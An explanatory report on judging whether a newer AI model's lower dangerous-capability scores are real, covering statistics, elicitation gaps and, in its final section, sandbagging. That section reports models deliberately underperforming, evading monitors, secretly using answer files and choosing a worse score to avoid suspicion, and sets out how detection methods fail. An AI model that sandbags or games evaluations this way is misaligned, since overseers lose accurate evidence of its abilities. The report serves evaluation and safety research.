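Someone deciding whether the new model is safe needs to know how capable it might be, and the upper end of the interval for the change gives a rough estimate. In the unpaired example, the upper end is +3.6, so the new model could still be nearly four points more capable than its predecessor, even though the difference is not statistically significant.

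A non-inferiority test turns this into a rule. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a small margin, which they fix in advance. For a dangerous capability the direction is reversed, and the developer has to show that the new model is not *more* capable by more than the margin. The new model passes only if the upper end of its interval is below that margin. With a margin of two points and the same observed fall of six, the results would be:

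| Evidence | 95% interval for the change | Rules out a gain of 2 points? | Shows a fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, paired | −18.2 to +6.2 | No | No |
| 200 questions, unpaired | −15.6 to +3.6 | No | No |
| 200 questions, paired | −12.1 to +0.1 | Yes | No |
| 800 questions, paired | −9.0 to −3.0 | Yes | Yes |

The rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests. If they only had to show "no significant increase", they would pass with the 50-question test, and even more easily with a smaller one.

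The developer must use judgement to set the margin, and should do so before seeing the scores. The margin should be small when the predecessor was already close to a capability threshold. Passing the test rules out only chance as an explanation for the lower scores, because a model that underperformed on purpose would also pass easily.

### How often chance produces a fall

Lower scores are common even when models are improving. If a new model's true gain is three points and the standard error of the difference is five, it will score lower than its predecessor 27% of the time. Over ten independent tests like this, the chance of at least one lower score is about 96%. A system card with no lower scores would be more surprising than one with two or three.

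Significant falls are rarer, but a long list of tests will produce some by chance. If there is no true change on any of ten independent tests, the chance of at least one fall that is significant at the one-sided 2.5% level is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 2.5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, a fall must then reach about 2.8 standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96. In the paired 200-question example, that threshold is 8.7 points, well above the six-point fall.

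Corrections like this can change the results a lot. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. The coding study by Zhou and colleagues corrected for repeated runs instead, and found that 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were indistinguishable.

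Developers should apply the correction for multiple comparisons when deciding what to claim, but evaluators can still investigate a fall in score that misses the corrected standard. It may have a cause worth finding, and reading a few transcripts to check takes little effort. Evaluators can also avoid much of the multiple-comparisons problem by naming one or two main tests for each domain before they see the results.

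### Record scores and saturated tests

A record score usually reflects both ability and good luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 60%, and each measured score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 65% on average. An eleventh model with a true score of 62% would still score about three points below that record on average.

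GPT-6.2 Astra scored three points lower on SecureBio's DNA-screening test than GPT-6 Astra, whose 0.728 was a record. Record scores tend to include some good luck, so luck may explain part of the fall, although OpenAI reports almost the same score, 0.726, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Running GPT-6 Astra again would remove the luck in its answers, but if the questions happened to suit that model, only new questions would help.

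Publishing the best of several results has a similar effect. On its test of protein mutations, OpenAI got 0.40 from GPT-6 Astra and 0.35 from a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and put the higher figure in its table. That is sensible for avoiding underestimates, but it puts a later model that runs only once at a disadvantage. On a test about how bat coronaviruses enter cells, ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43, so Astra appears to have fallen only if the ordinary version's score is used.

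When a model has nearly saturated a test, its successor has little room to score higher and plenty of room to score lower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so the next model can only match that score or do worse. The practical ceiling can also be far below 100%, for instance when the answer key contains errors.

Anthropic's influence-campaign test shows how saturation complicates a safety decision. The model runs a simulated social media operation lasting several weeks, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame social divisions. The simulation bans accounts and limits posting, which tests whether the model adapts. A rubric gives each attempt up to 32 points, and the published score is the median of eight attempts at the hardest level.

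| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its category for models that can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic still classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and no longer separated models near the threshold, and because its targets were simulated users, who may not react as people do.

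The point about simulated users is a good reason to doubt that the model has reached Tier 2. Saturation is a weaker reason, because a model at the ceiling may be far more capable than the test can show. Anyone who compares the next model with this one should not treat "inconclusive" as "below Tier 2". If the next model scores 27, the drop will be hard to interpret, because chance could easily move the median of eight attempts by a point or two, but a score of 15 would need an explanation.

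Anthropic gives no confidence intervals for these medians, but anyone with the eight scores could calculate one. For eight independent attempts, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score contains the true median about 93% of the time.

### What system cards report

Current system cards report uncertainty inconsistently. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives 95% bootstrap intervals for the virology and DNA-screening scores but none for the differences between models. The DNA-screening test covers only ten pathogens, and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow for samples that small. Several other tables in the card highlight the best score and note that the ranking does not account for the margin of error.

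The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% intervals for its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and of deliberate underperformance. The underperformance tests use three answers per question, and their intervals will be too narrow if OpenAI treated those answers as independent. OpenAI also calls a drop on one image-safety test "not statistically significant" without naming its method. The text of the card reports the biology scores as percentages without intervals.

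Even where error bars appear, readers may not know what they mean. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Anthropic and the data company Scale AI have both published error bars without explaining exactly what they show. A reader who mistakes a bar showing one standard error for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is. The same article reports that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test.

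In the standard set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. This would help, but a reader comparing two models also needs the paired difference or the results for each question.

Without those, a reader can still do the unpaired calculation from two scores and the number of questions. Mythos 5.1 scored one point lower than Mythos 5 on the updated virology test. If Anthropic used all 322 questions once each, the interval for the change runs from −8.6 to +6.6 points. On this test alone, Mythos 5.1 could therefore be more than six points better than Mythos 5.

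## Finding out whether the new model was tested below its ability

Even after a careful comparison and a check for chance, a drop in score can still be due to weak elicitation. The evaluator therefore has to find out how much better each model would do with more help.

### Why the elicitation gap can be larger for a new model

Evaluators have often spent weeks adapting their harness to earlier models, writing prompts to compensate for the instructions those models ignore and the tools they misuse. A new model tested in the same harness gets some advice it doesn't need and none that addresses its own errors. The amount of tuning can also vary widely between models. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did lighter work on the others.

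McFadyen and colleagues also found that a fixed token limit tends to lower newer models' scores more than older models' scores. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. The longest tasks are often the ones that only the new model could solve. None of the models AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, the 20-hour network takeover, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

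The tools may not suit the new model either. When OpenAI's security experts tested whether GPT-6 Astra could break into a widely used web browser, they ran it in Codex, the company's own coding harness, with up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. An outside tester who ran a single agent in a plain harness for an afternoon would probably have recorded a failure.

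New models may refuse more often, as Astra did on several biology tests. Outside evaluators may also get a new model only shortly before release, whereas the public has had months to find good ways of using its predecessor. AISI could not complete its agentic tests of how well Astra can evade monitoring, and it said that limited testing time had made its analysis shallower.

### The same two models in two harnesses

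Suppose a developer has an old harness, which it built around the old model, and a new one. It runs both models in both. These scores are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 48% | 41% | −7 |
| New model | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| New model minus old model | −6 | +14 | |

If the developer had used only the old harness, it would have reported a fall from 48% to 42%. When each model is tested in the harness where it scores higher, the score rises from 48% to 55%. Using only the new harness would exaggerate the gain, because the old model scores lower in it than in the old harness.

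Running both models in the old harness treats them unequally, because it was tuned only for the older one. It does show what happens if a user swaps in the new model and changes nothing else. To learn what a change in training did to the model, it is better to spend the same number of hours tuning for each model, in separate harnesses if necessary. To judge risk, the evaluator needs to tune for each model until further work stops helping, which gives an estimate of how much a determined user could get out of it.

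If the test has 200 tasks, neither the six-point fall nor the seven-point gain is statistically significant, since each has a margin of error of about ten points. The evidence that the harness matters is stronger, because changing it helped the new model 20 points more than it helped the old one, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 34 points. So the developer could fairly say that the old harness was a poor test of the new model, but not yet that the new model is better.

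Gaps of this size do occur. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web research, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The simplest harness had the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness. That figure excludes attempts that a software bug spoiled, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points.

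Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. But among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most from the structured harnesses on the harder questions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make up for a poor set-up. However, the simplest harness had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the gain may come from the tools.

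Complete reversals like the invented one seem to be less common. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Among 10 models and 10 harnesses with enough overlap to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. Two models swapped order between harnesses in 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gap between them was small both times.

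This is less reassuring when comparing a model with its successor. The model's share of the variation in scores is large because Bulut's models ranged from very weak to very strong, whereas a model and its successor may be only a few points apart. Bulut's predictions of a model's score in a new harness, based on its results in other harnesses, were off by 7.4 points on average, which is more than the whole fall in the invented case.

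Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found that the answer depends heavily on the test. They estimated how well rankings of models carry over from one harness to another, on a scale where 1 means perfectly, and got values from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. Nine of their 22 benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses, so the individual values are rough. Their formula also shows why a longer test is no cure. With an endless supply of tasks, the reliability of a ranking would be

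reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_pair / h)

Suppose the variance that comes from particular pairings of model and harness is half the variance between models. One harness then gives a reliability of 0.67, two give 0.80 and four give 0.89. These figures don't depend on the number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues calculated that unlimited tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.10 on the benchmarks they studied. An evaluator with money for more runs may therefore learn more from a second harness than from more questions.

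### Reading and sorting the failed runs

Closing an elicitation gap starts with reading the transcripts of failed runs. In guidelines published in March 2024, METR sorts these failures into three types. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on nearly every task. Real failures have no obvious fix. Trade-offs are habits, such as checking every step, that help on some tasks and hurt on others.

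Suppose the evaluator reads the new model's 116 failures in the old harness and finds this:

| What went wrong | Runs | Type | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness rejected the format of a tool call | 18 | Spurious | Fix the harness and rerun |
| The model refused | 12 | Spurious | Rerun with a helpful-only version |
| The model checked its work until the tokens ran out | 20 | Trade-off | Adjust the prompt on other tasks, or raise the budget |
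| The model misunderstood the technical problem | 66 | Real | Try to improve on other tasks, then accept what remains |

METR lets the evaluator either repair a spurious failure and rerun it or count it as a success. Counting all 30 as successes would raise the score from 42% to 57%, which is an upper bound. If the 30 tasks are about as hard for the model as the other 170, rerunning them would raise the score to about 49%. Both figures are above the old model's 48%, but the evaluator must sort the old model's failures in the same way before drawing any conclusion.

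It isn't always clear whether a problem is spurious or real. METR suggests that a problem is spurious if an attentive person without expert knowledge could notice and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty has a spurious problem, but one that misjudges difficulty in both directions probably has a real one.

One of METR's checks is especially useful when a new model scores lower: whether it is noticeably worse than the previous generation at following instructions, formatting tool calls or making a reasonable attempt at the goal. If it is, the evaluator should suspect the set-up before the model's ability. A low success rate on easy tasks is another warning sign. METR also says that evaluators shouldn't exclude or repeat runs in ways that lower the total, since a developer that wants a low score could abuse that freedom.

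METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and called them informed guesses.

### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

Correcting a score for refusals works well only when the model refuses few questions. SecureBio compared a pre-release OpenAI checkpoint with other models on questions about laboratory methods in molecular biology. The checkpoint refused nothing and scored 56.2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions but scored higher on the ones it answered. Those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest, so nobody can tell from these figures which model knew more.

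Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so evaluators can test a helpful-only version, which attempts everything. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the fully trained model kept refusing to run influence campaigns, so testing it would not have measured its skill. The helpful-only version attempted them but remained well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own.

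Results from a helpful-only model can also rule out refusals as the explanation for a low score. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on the retired protein-binding test, and so did OpenAI's helpful-only version.

The extra training that makes a model helpful-only can also change its performance. OpenAI's helpful-only Astra did slightly better than the ordinary version on a test of predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, with an error of 12.58 against 13.13, but worse on the protein-mutation test. METR advises using whichever version performs best, which means running both on at least a sample of tasks.

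### Tuning on separate tasks

Once the obvious faults are gone, the evaluator can improve the prompts, tools and memory for the new model. This tuning has to use development tasks that resemble the test but aren't part of it. If the evaluator tuned on the test itself, the score might rise only because the prompts had come to contain hints about those tasks.

METR describes a loop in which the evaluator runs the model on the development tasks, finds the most important causes of failure, fixes what can be fixed, and repeats. The loop ends when the evaluator has worked on every major type of failure, or has worked on the five biggest and new ones keep appearing. The evaluator runs the model on the real test only after the loop ends. A score that is much higher on the development tasks than on the test suggests that the tuning was too specific to the development tasks.

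AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) applies ordinary scientific practices to elicitation. AISI's researchers first measure a baseline, run a small pilot, and keep the test data out of the tuning. They also record what failed to help, so that colleagues don't try it again. When two models are being compared, these records also show how much elicitation work each one received.

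The evaluator can also test the procedure. METR recommends applying it to a well-known model to see whether the score comes out as expected. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a model trained to hide an ability until it receives a password. If the procedure can't recover an ability the evaluator knows is there, a low score for the new model is only weak evidence that its ability is low.

Starace cites a 2025 study in which stronger elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62.2%. That model is now several generations old, so the same gain can't be assumed for current models.

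### Raising the computing budget until the curve flattens

An effort curve shows the score at every token budget up to the limit. One set of long runs is enough to draw it, because the evaluator can note how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve like this:

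g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The result, g, is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as nearly flat. If the new model scores 52% at 25 million tokens and 55% at 50 million, g is about 10, so the curve is climbing steeply. For the curve to count as flat, the last doubling has to add less than 0.3 points. On a test of 200 tasks with one attempt each, one more success adds 0.5 points, so the curve is flat only if the model solves nothing new in the second half of the budget.

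By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. All six models tested on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, the medical test, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

How much a larger token budget raises scores depends a lot on how tight the original limit was. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On TerminalBench, raising it from the usual 7.3 million to 10 million added only 1.3 points. AISI's summary of this research reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so most of the gain came before the usual limit. In hacking, AISI estimated that the best models complete tasks of about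 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate with 50 million.

A curve can flatten before the test has reached the model's full ability. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. A limit on turns or poor memory management can also flatten the curve, and then more tokens won't help until the evaluator changes the harness. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness for all their main tests, which makes the models easier to compare but may have held some of them back.

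Their scoring was also generous because the models could submit many answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was correct, but 9.3 when it wasn't. Which figure is more realistic depends on the risk being tested. Hackers usually find out quickly whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks in a laboratory to find out. A test with instant feedback could therefore overstate how much the model would help someone grow a virus.

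Long runs are affordable for many tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 per model. That is little for a company deciding whether to release a model, but could be a lot for a small outside group.

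AISI also describes a method, proposed by the company Irregular, for choosing a token budget. The evaluator picks the budget with the lowest cost per success, counting the cost of failed attempts. This works well for estimating what an attack would cost, but the chosen budget can be too small to measure the model's full ability. Suppose a run costs $3 at 10 million tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, and costs $10 at 50 million and succeeds 55% of the time. The smaller budget is cheaper per success ($7.50 against about $18), but an attacker who could afford the larger one would succeed more often.

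Whatever limit the evaluator chooses, the predecessor needs the same range of budgets.

### Fine-tuning on similar tasks

If the score is still low, the evaluator can train a copy of the model on tasks like those in the test and rerun the test. This step comes last because it takes suitable examples, time and the access needed to train the model, which outsiders may not have. It is most relevant when an attacker could also train the model this way. METR mentions openly published models, stolen models, and models that a company's own staff could modify.

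Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, but it can also teach the model new ones, so a jump in score after a little training is better evidence of hidden ability than a jump after a lot. Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability the model has. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, where AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training the agents to imitate the humans could have made them worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to grade them. An unsuccessful attempt at fine-tuning is therefore only moderate evidence that the ability is missing.

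### How much elicitation is enough

Redwood Research distinguishes between two limits an evaluator might want to establish. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of the model by prompting it, building tools around it or training it further. A red team plays the attackers, and the estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as the real attackers. For instance, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more skill and labour than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model.

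"Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model itself might do in real use that it didn't do in the test, either because new conditions could bring out dangerous behaviour or because the model might have underperformed deliberately. The evaluator tries to build a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one plausibly could. A skilled red team isn't enough, because the model may not be cooperating.

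Evaluators can partly check whether a new model was tested below its ability by testing a helpful-only version. If the model is generally reluctant to help with anything harmful, that reluctance will show up during helpful-only training, which will probably remove it. But the training may not change a model that holds back only on a few strategically important tests. So if a new model still scores low after a strong red team has worked on it, the evaluator has learned a good deal about what attackers could do with it, but much less about what the model might do in other conditions.

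Critics can object that elicitation has no natural end. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget in its hacking tests raised the success rate by about the same amount, and someone might later find a better prompt or tool. Anyone who dislikes a low score can therefore say that the evaluators didn't try hard enough, and no amount of testing would prove them wrong.

The usual reply is that a safety decision depends on what realistic attackers could do with a model, not on the most it could ever do, and that the developer can describe those attackers. AISI's protocol considers their technical skill, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can pay for. The developer then puts at least as much effort into testing the model as those attackers would put into using it, and adds a stated margin for what it missed.

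For example, a developer's testers might get 55% from the new model. If outsiders eventually beat the developer's best pre-release scores for its last three models by 3, 5 and 8 points, the developer adds 8 points and compares 63% with its capability threshold. A later outside score of 70% would show that the margin was too small. METR asks for a similar process, in which evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their margin is sufficient, and ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong.

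This reply seems reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and tighten its safeguards if necessary. It is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the red team would have to match the whole research community, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Margins based on older models may also be too small, because newer models gain much more from large budgets. A new model probably needs a wider margin than its predecessor, because users have already found many of the tricks that work on the older model.

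### What developers disclose about their elicitation

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI described the tools and repeated attempts they had used in dangerous-capability tests, and only those two had tested helpful-only models. None of the seven reported fine-tuning a model for a particular dangerous task. Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports were hard to compare, because Anthropic gave its models 30 attempts at some hacking challenges and OpenAI gave its models 12.

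The GPT-6 Astra card gives more detail. For ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports an effort curve showing success as a function of tokens. For its browser test, the card gives the harness, the number of helper agents and the hours, and it includes helpful-only scores for several biology tests. On elicitation in general, it says only that OpenAI tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". That doesn't tell a reader whether Astra got as much tuning as GPT-5.6 Sol, which they would need to know to interpret a lower score.

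Anthropic says on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that it generally ran each model at its highest available effort setting, so the comparison is close to best-effort for reasoning. But the scores for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 generally come from runs with safeguards on, so low scores for these models may reflect blocked requests. Anthropic also warns that different companies' scores on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks, come from different tasks.

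Readers can use disclosed test budgets to judge whether a model had enough resources, as an outside review did in September 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5.1 got one million tokens and two hours of tool use for a task that involved designing RNA sequences, while human participants got two to three hours. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimated from token prices and researchers' wages that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Money is a crude way to compare a person with a model, and the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But the model hadn't saturated the task, so they asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or explain why one million tokens was enough.

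## Checking whether the model underperformed deliberately

Better prompts, tools and budgets help a model that is trying to succeed, but they may do little for one that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. So if a new model still scores lower than its predecessor after serious elicitation work, the evaluator should check for sandbagging before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

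### What counts as sandbagging

Anthropic worries mainly about a model that underperforms only when it recognises a pre-release test. A model might do this to avoid the extra scrutiny or safeguards that a high score would bring.

Refusal, low effort and under-elicitation can each lower a score as much as sandbagging does. A model that refuses declines the task openly. A model that makes little effort gives up early or answers too briefly, usually on harmless tasks as well. An under-elicited model does better once it has the right tools or enough tokens. A sandbagging model conceals that it could do better, for instance by giving a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

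A model can fail to show an ability it has without planning to hide it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model not to refuse may teach it to give quietly worse answers instead, if the training addresses only explicit refusals. This is a problem for evaluators who use helpful-only models to rule out refusals. A shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could also leave a model that has the knowledge but doesn't show it. The hidden ability matters to an evaluator estimating what attackers could do, whether or not the model planned to hide it, but a model with a plan is more worrying because it might be hiding things on other tests too.

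### Underperforming on request and unprompted

There is plenty of evidence that models can underperform when told or trained to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors when told to underperform. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to withhold security flaws they had noticed in code. Their best version kept withholding them despite repeated prompting and some kinds of further training. The study was about models that hold back on safety work, so it is only indirect evidence about models that hide a dangerous ability in a test.

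There is much less evidence of unprompted sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests. In April 2026 Anthropic reported one possible case. Claude Mythos Preview had to train a small model and submit that model's predictions. It found the correct answers in files it wasn't expected to open, used them to build several unfairly accurate submissions, and then picked one with a worse score because a near-perfect one would look suspicious. Anthropic found this concerning but didn't consider it a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to seem less capable.

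Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe related behaviour in high-stakes simulations, where AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These were invented scenarios, not capability tests, but they make it harder to argue that current models would never deceive the people supervising them.

### Why evaluation awareness matters

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model needs it to sandbag selectively, since otherwise it would have to hold back with ordinary users too. Showing that a model can't recognise tests would therefore almost rule out selective sandbagging. The ability to recognise them is only weak evidence of sandbagging, because honest models have it too.

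For example, suppose an evaluator puts the chance of sandbagging at 2% and expects 90% of honest models to recognise the test. The estimate should rise only to about 2.2% if the evaluator learns that the new model recognised the test, and fall close to zero if the evaluator learns that it couldn't.

Evaluators can rarely give that second kind of reassurance any more. AISI tested Claude Opus 5 before its release and warned, in Anthropic's July 2026 card, that every model it tested could tell its evaluations from real use when asked. AISI wasn't sure whether models can act on this recognition without mentioning it, but it saw evidence that they can to some extent.

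Models may also recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one long simulated conversation, the model was supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to a scored exercise. In this case, the model handled the conversation well. Such descriptions can be wrong in their details, and Anthropic gives more weight to recurring themes.

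The evaluator should also check how often the predecessor recognised that the same test was a test. If it did so just as often and still scored higher, awareness of being tested can't by itself explain the new model's lower score.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI tested detection methods in a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, trained some of them to sandbag, and chose the tests. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. To win outright, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and 50% or less for every honest model, and give clear evidence for each accusation.

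Two of the five models sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Both did better when the prompt contained a secret trigger, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

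The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. These were its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
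| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the team was right only about Oak. It wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, it was right about Cedar and Maple but had changed its mind about Oak, so it got two out of five right, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each model would do on average. The percentages are probably more extreme than the team's real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

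The blue team had done better in an earlier practice round. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest model. The red team had trained these sandbaggers on the output of a model instructed to underperform, and some of their mistakes were obviously deliberate.

Someone comparing a new model with its predecessor has an advantage that the blue team lacked. The rules barred the team from comparing the five models with one another or working out which models they came from. Anyone comparing Cedar with its parent model would probably have noticed the lower scores quickly, but would still have had to find the cause.

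### Looking for signs in the answers

The easiest method is to read the transcripts for mistakes that look deliberate. This failed against Cedar because the red team had trained Cedar to copy a real, weaker model, so it made the mistakes that an honest model would make. The method also produced false alarms. For example, an AI reviewer concluded that Baobab might have been aiming for 50% because it scored 49.9%.

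Yew, a small reference model with padding added, caused the most instructive false alarm for anyone investigating a lower score. The team expected a large model to beat the unpadded reference model, and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Evaluators who expect every new model to improve could easily make the same mistake.

**Neighbouring skills.** A score far below what the model's related skills predict can reveal narrow sandbagging, such as Oak's. Comparing scores this way can miss a model like Cedar, which held back on many tests at once, so that no single score stood out. The red team chose that strategy partly for this reason. A gap can also have other causes, such as refusals, so an evaluator who finds one still needs to investigate why the score is low.

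**Below-chance answers.** Psychologists use two-option questions to test whether someone is faking memory loss. Someone who has truly forgotten the answers will still get about half right by guessing. Someone who gets far fewer right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. Few fakers score that badly, so a score that isn't well below half doesn't rule out faking.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would give 10%. No model scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, falling from 49.2% to 30.0% in economics, but it did so by favouring options in the middle of the list. It chose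 E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points.

The two models that ignored the instruction could avoid right answers when Cacioli asked for the least likely option, and their scores then fell as low as 2.4%. So "underperform" and "avoid the correct answer" were different tasks for these models. Cacioli suggests checking for a sudden preference for certain answer positions, which would have exposed Llama-3-8B immediately. The models were small by current standards and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so a frontier model might well underperform differently.

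A below-chance score can also have an innocent cause. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on the retired protein-binding test, but GPT-5.6 Sol also scored below chance there, and a problem with the task or the answer format seems more likely than two models hiding the same skill. On the Virology Capabilities Test, guessing succeeds so rarely that a score can hardly fall below chance.

A developer can test several checkpoints of the new model. Anthropic does this, and bases its final judgement on the trend as well as on the release candidate's results. Suppose a biology test gives 41%, 50% and 58% at three successive checkpoints, then 49% at the last. The evaluator should ask what training happened just before the fall, and whether the model began to recognise the test around then. If the test has 200 questions, a nine-point fall could still be chance unless the evaluator compares the checkpoints' answers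 question by question. If the fall is real, refusal training could explain it as well as sandbagging could, and testing a helpful-only version would help to distinguish them. Comparing checkpoints would not expose a model that had held back from the start, because its scores would show no fall. Outside testers also seldom get the checkpoints.

### Looking inside the model

Adding random noise to a model's weights usually makes it worse. If the model is suppressing an ability, though, the noise may disrupt the suppression first and raise the score. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried this on Cedar and Oak and divided each model's best score under noise by its ordinary score. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing well. A model with an ordinary score of 50% would therefore rise to about 55% if it were sandbagging and 52%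 if it weren't, and an evaluator with 200 questions couldn't tell those apart. Some rise is likely even in a model that isn't sandbagging, because the ratio uses the best result from several noise levels. The method had worked much better on models merely prompted to sandbag, whose scores roughly doubled.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish activity under instructions to be honest from activity under instructions to be dishonest. The probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests, and trusting them would have improved the team's first set of answers. The team had some reason not to trust them, since double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and Maple looked suspicious until the researchers used a broader set of ordinary conversations as the baseline.

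The team tested its probes by telling each model to sandbag and checking whether the probe's reading rose as the score fell. Oak's probe failed this test, so the team was right to ignore it. Evaluators should run the same test before relying on any probe, although a probe that detects instructed sandbagging may still miss the unprompted kind.

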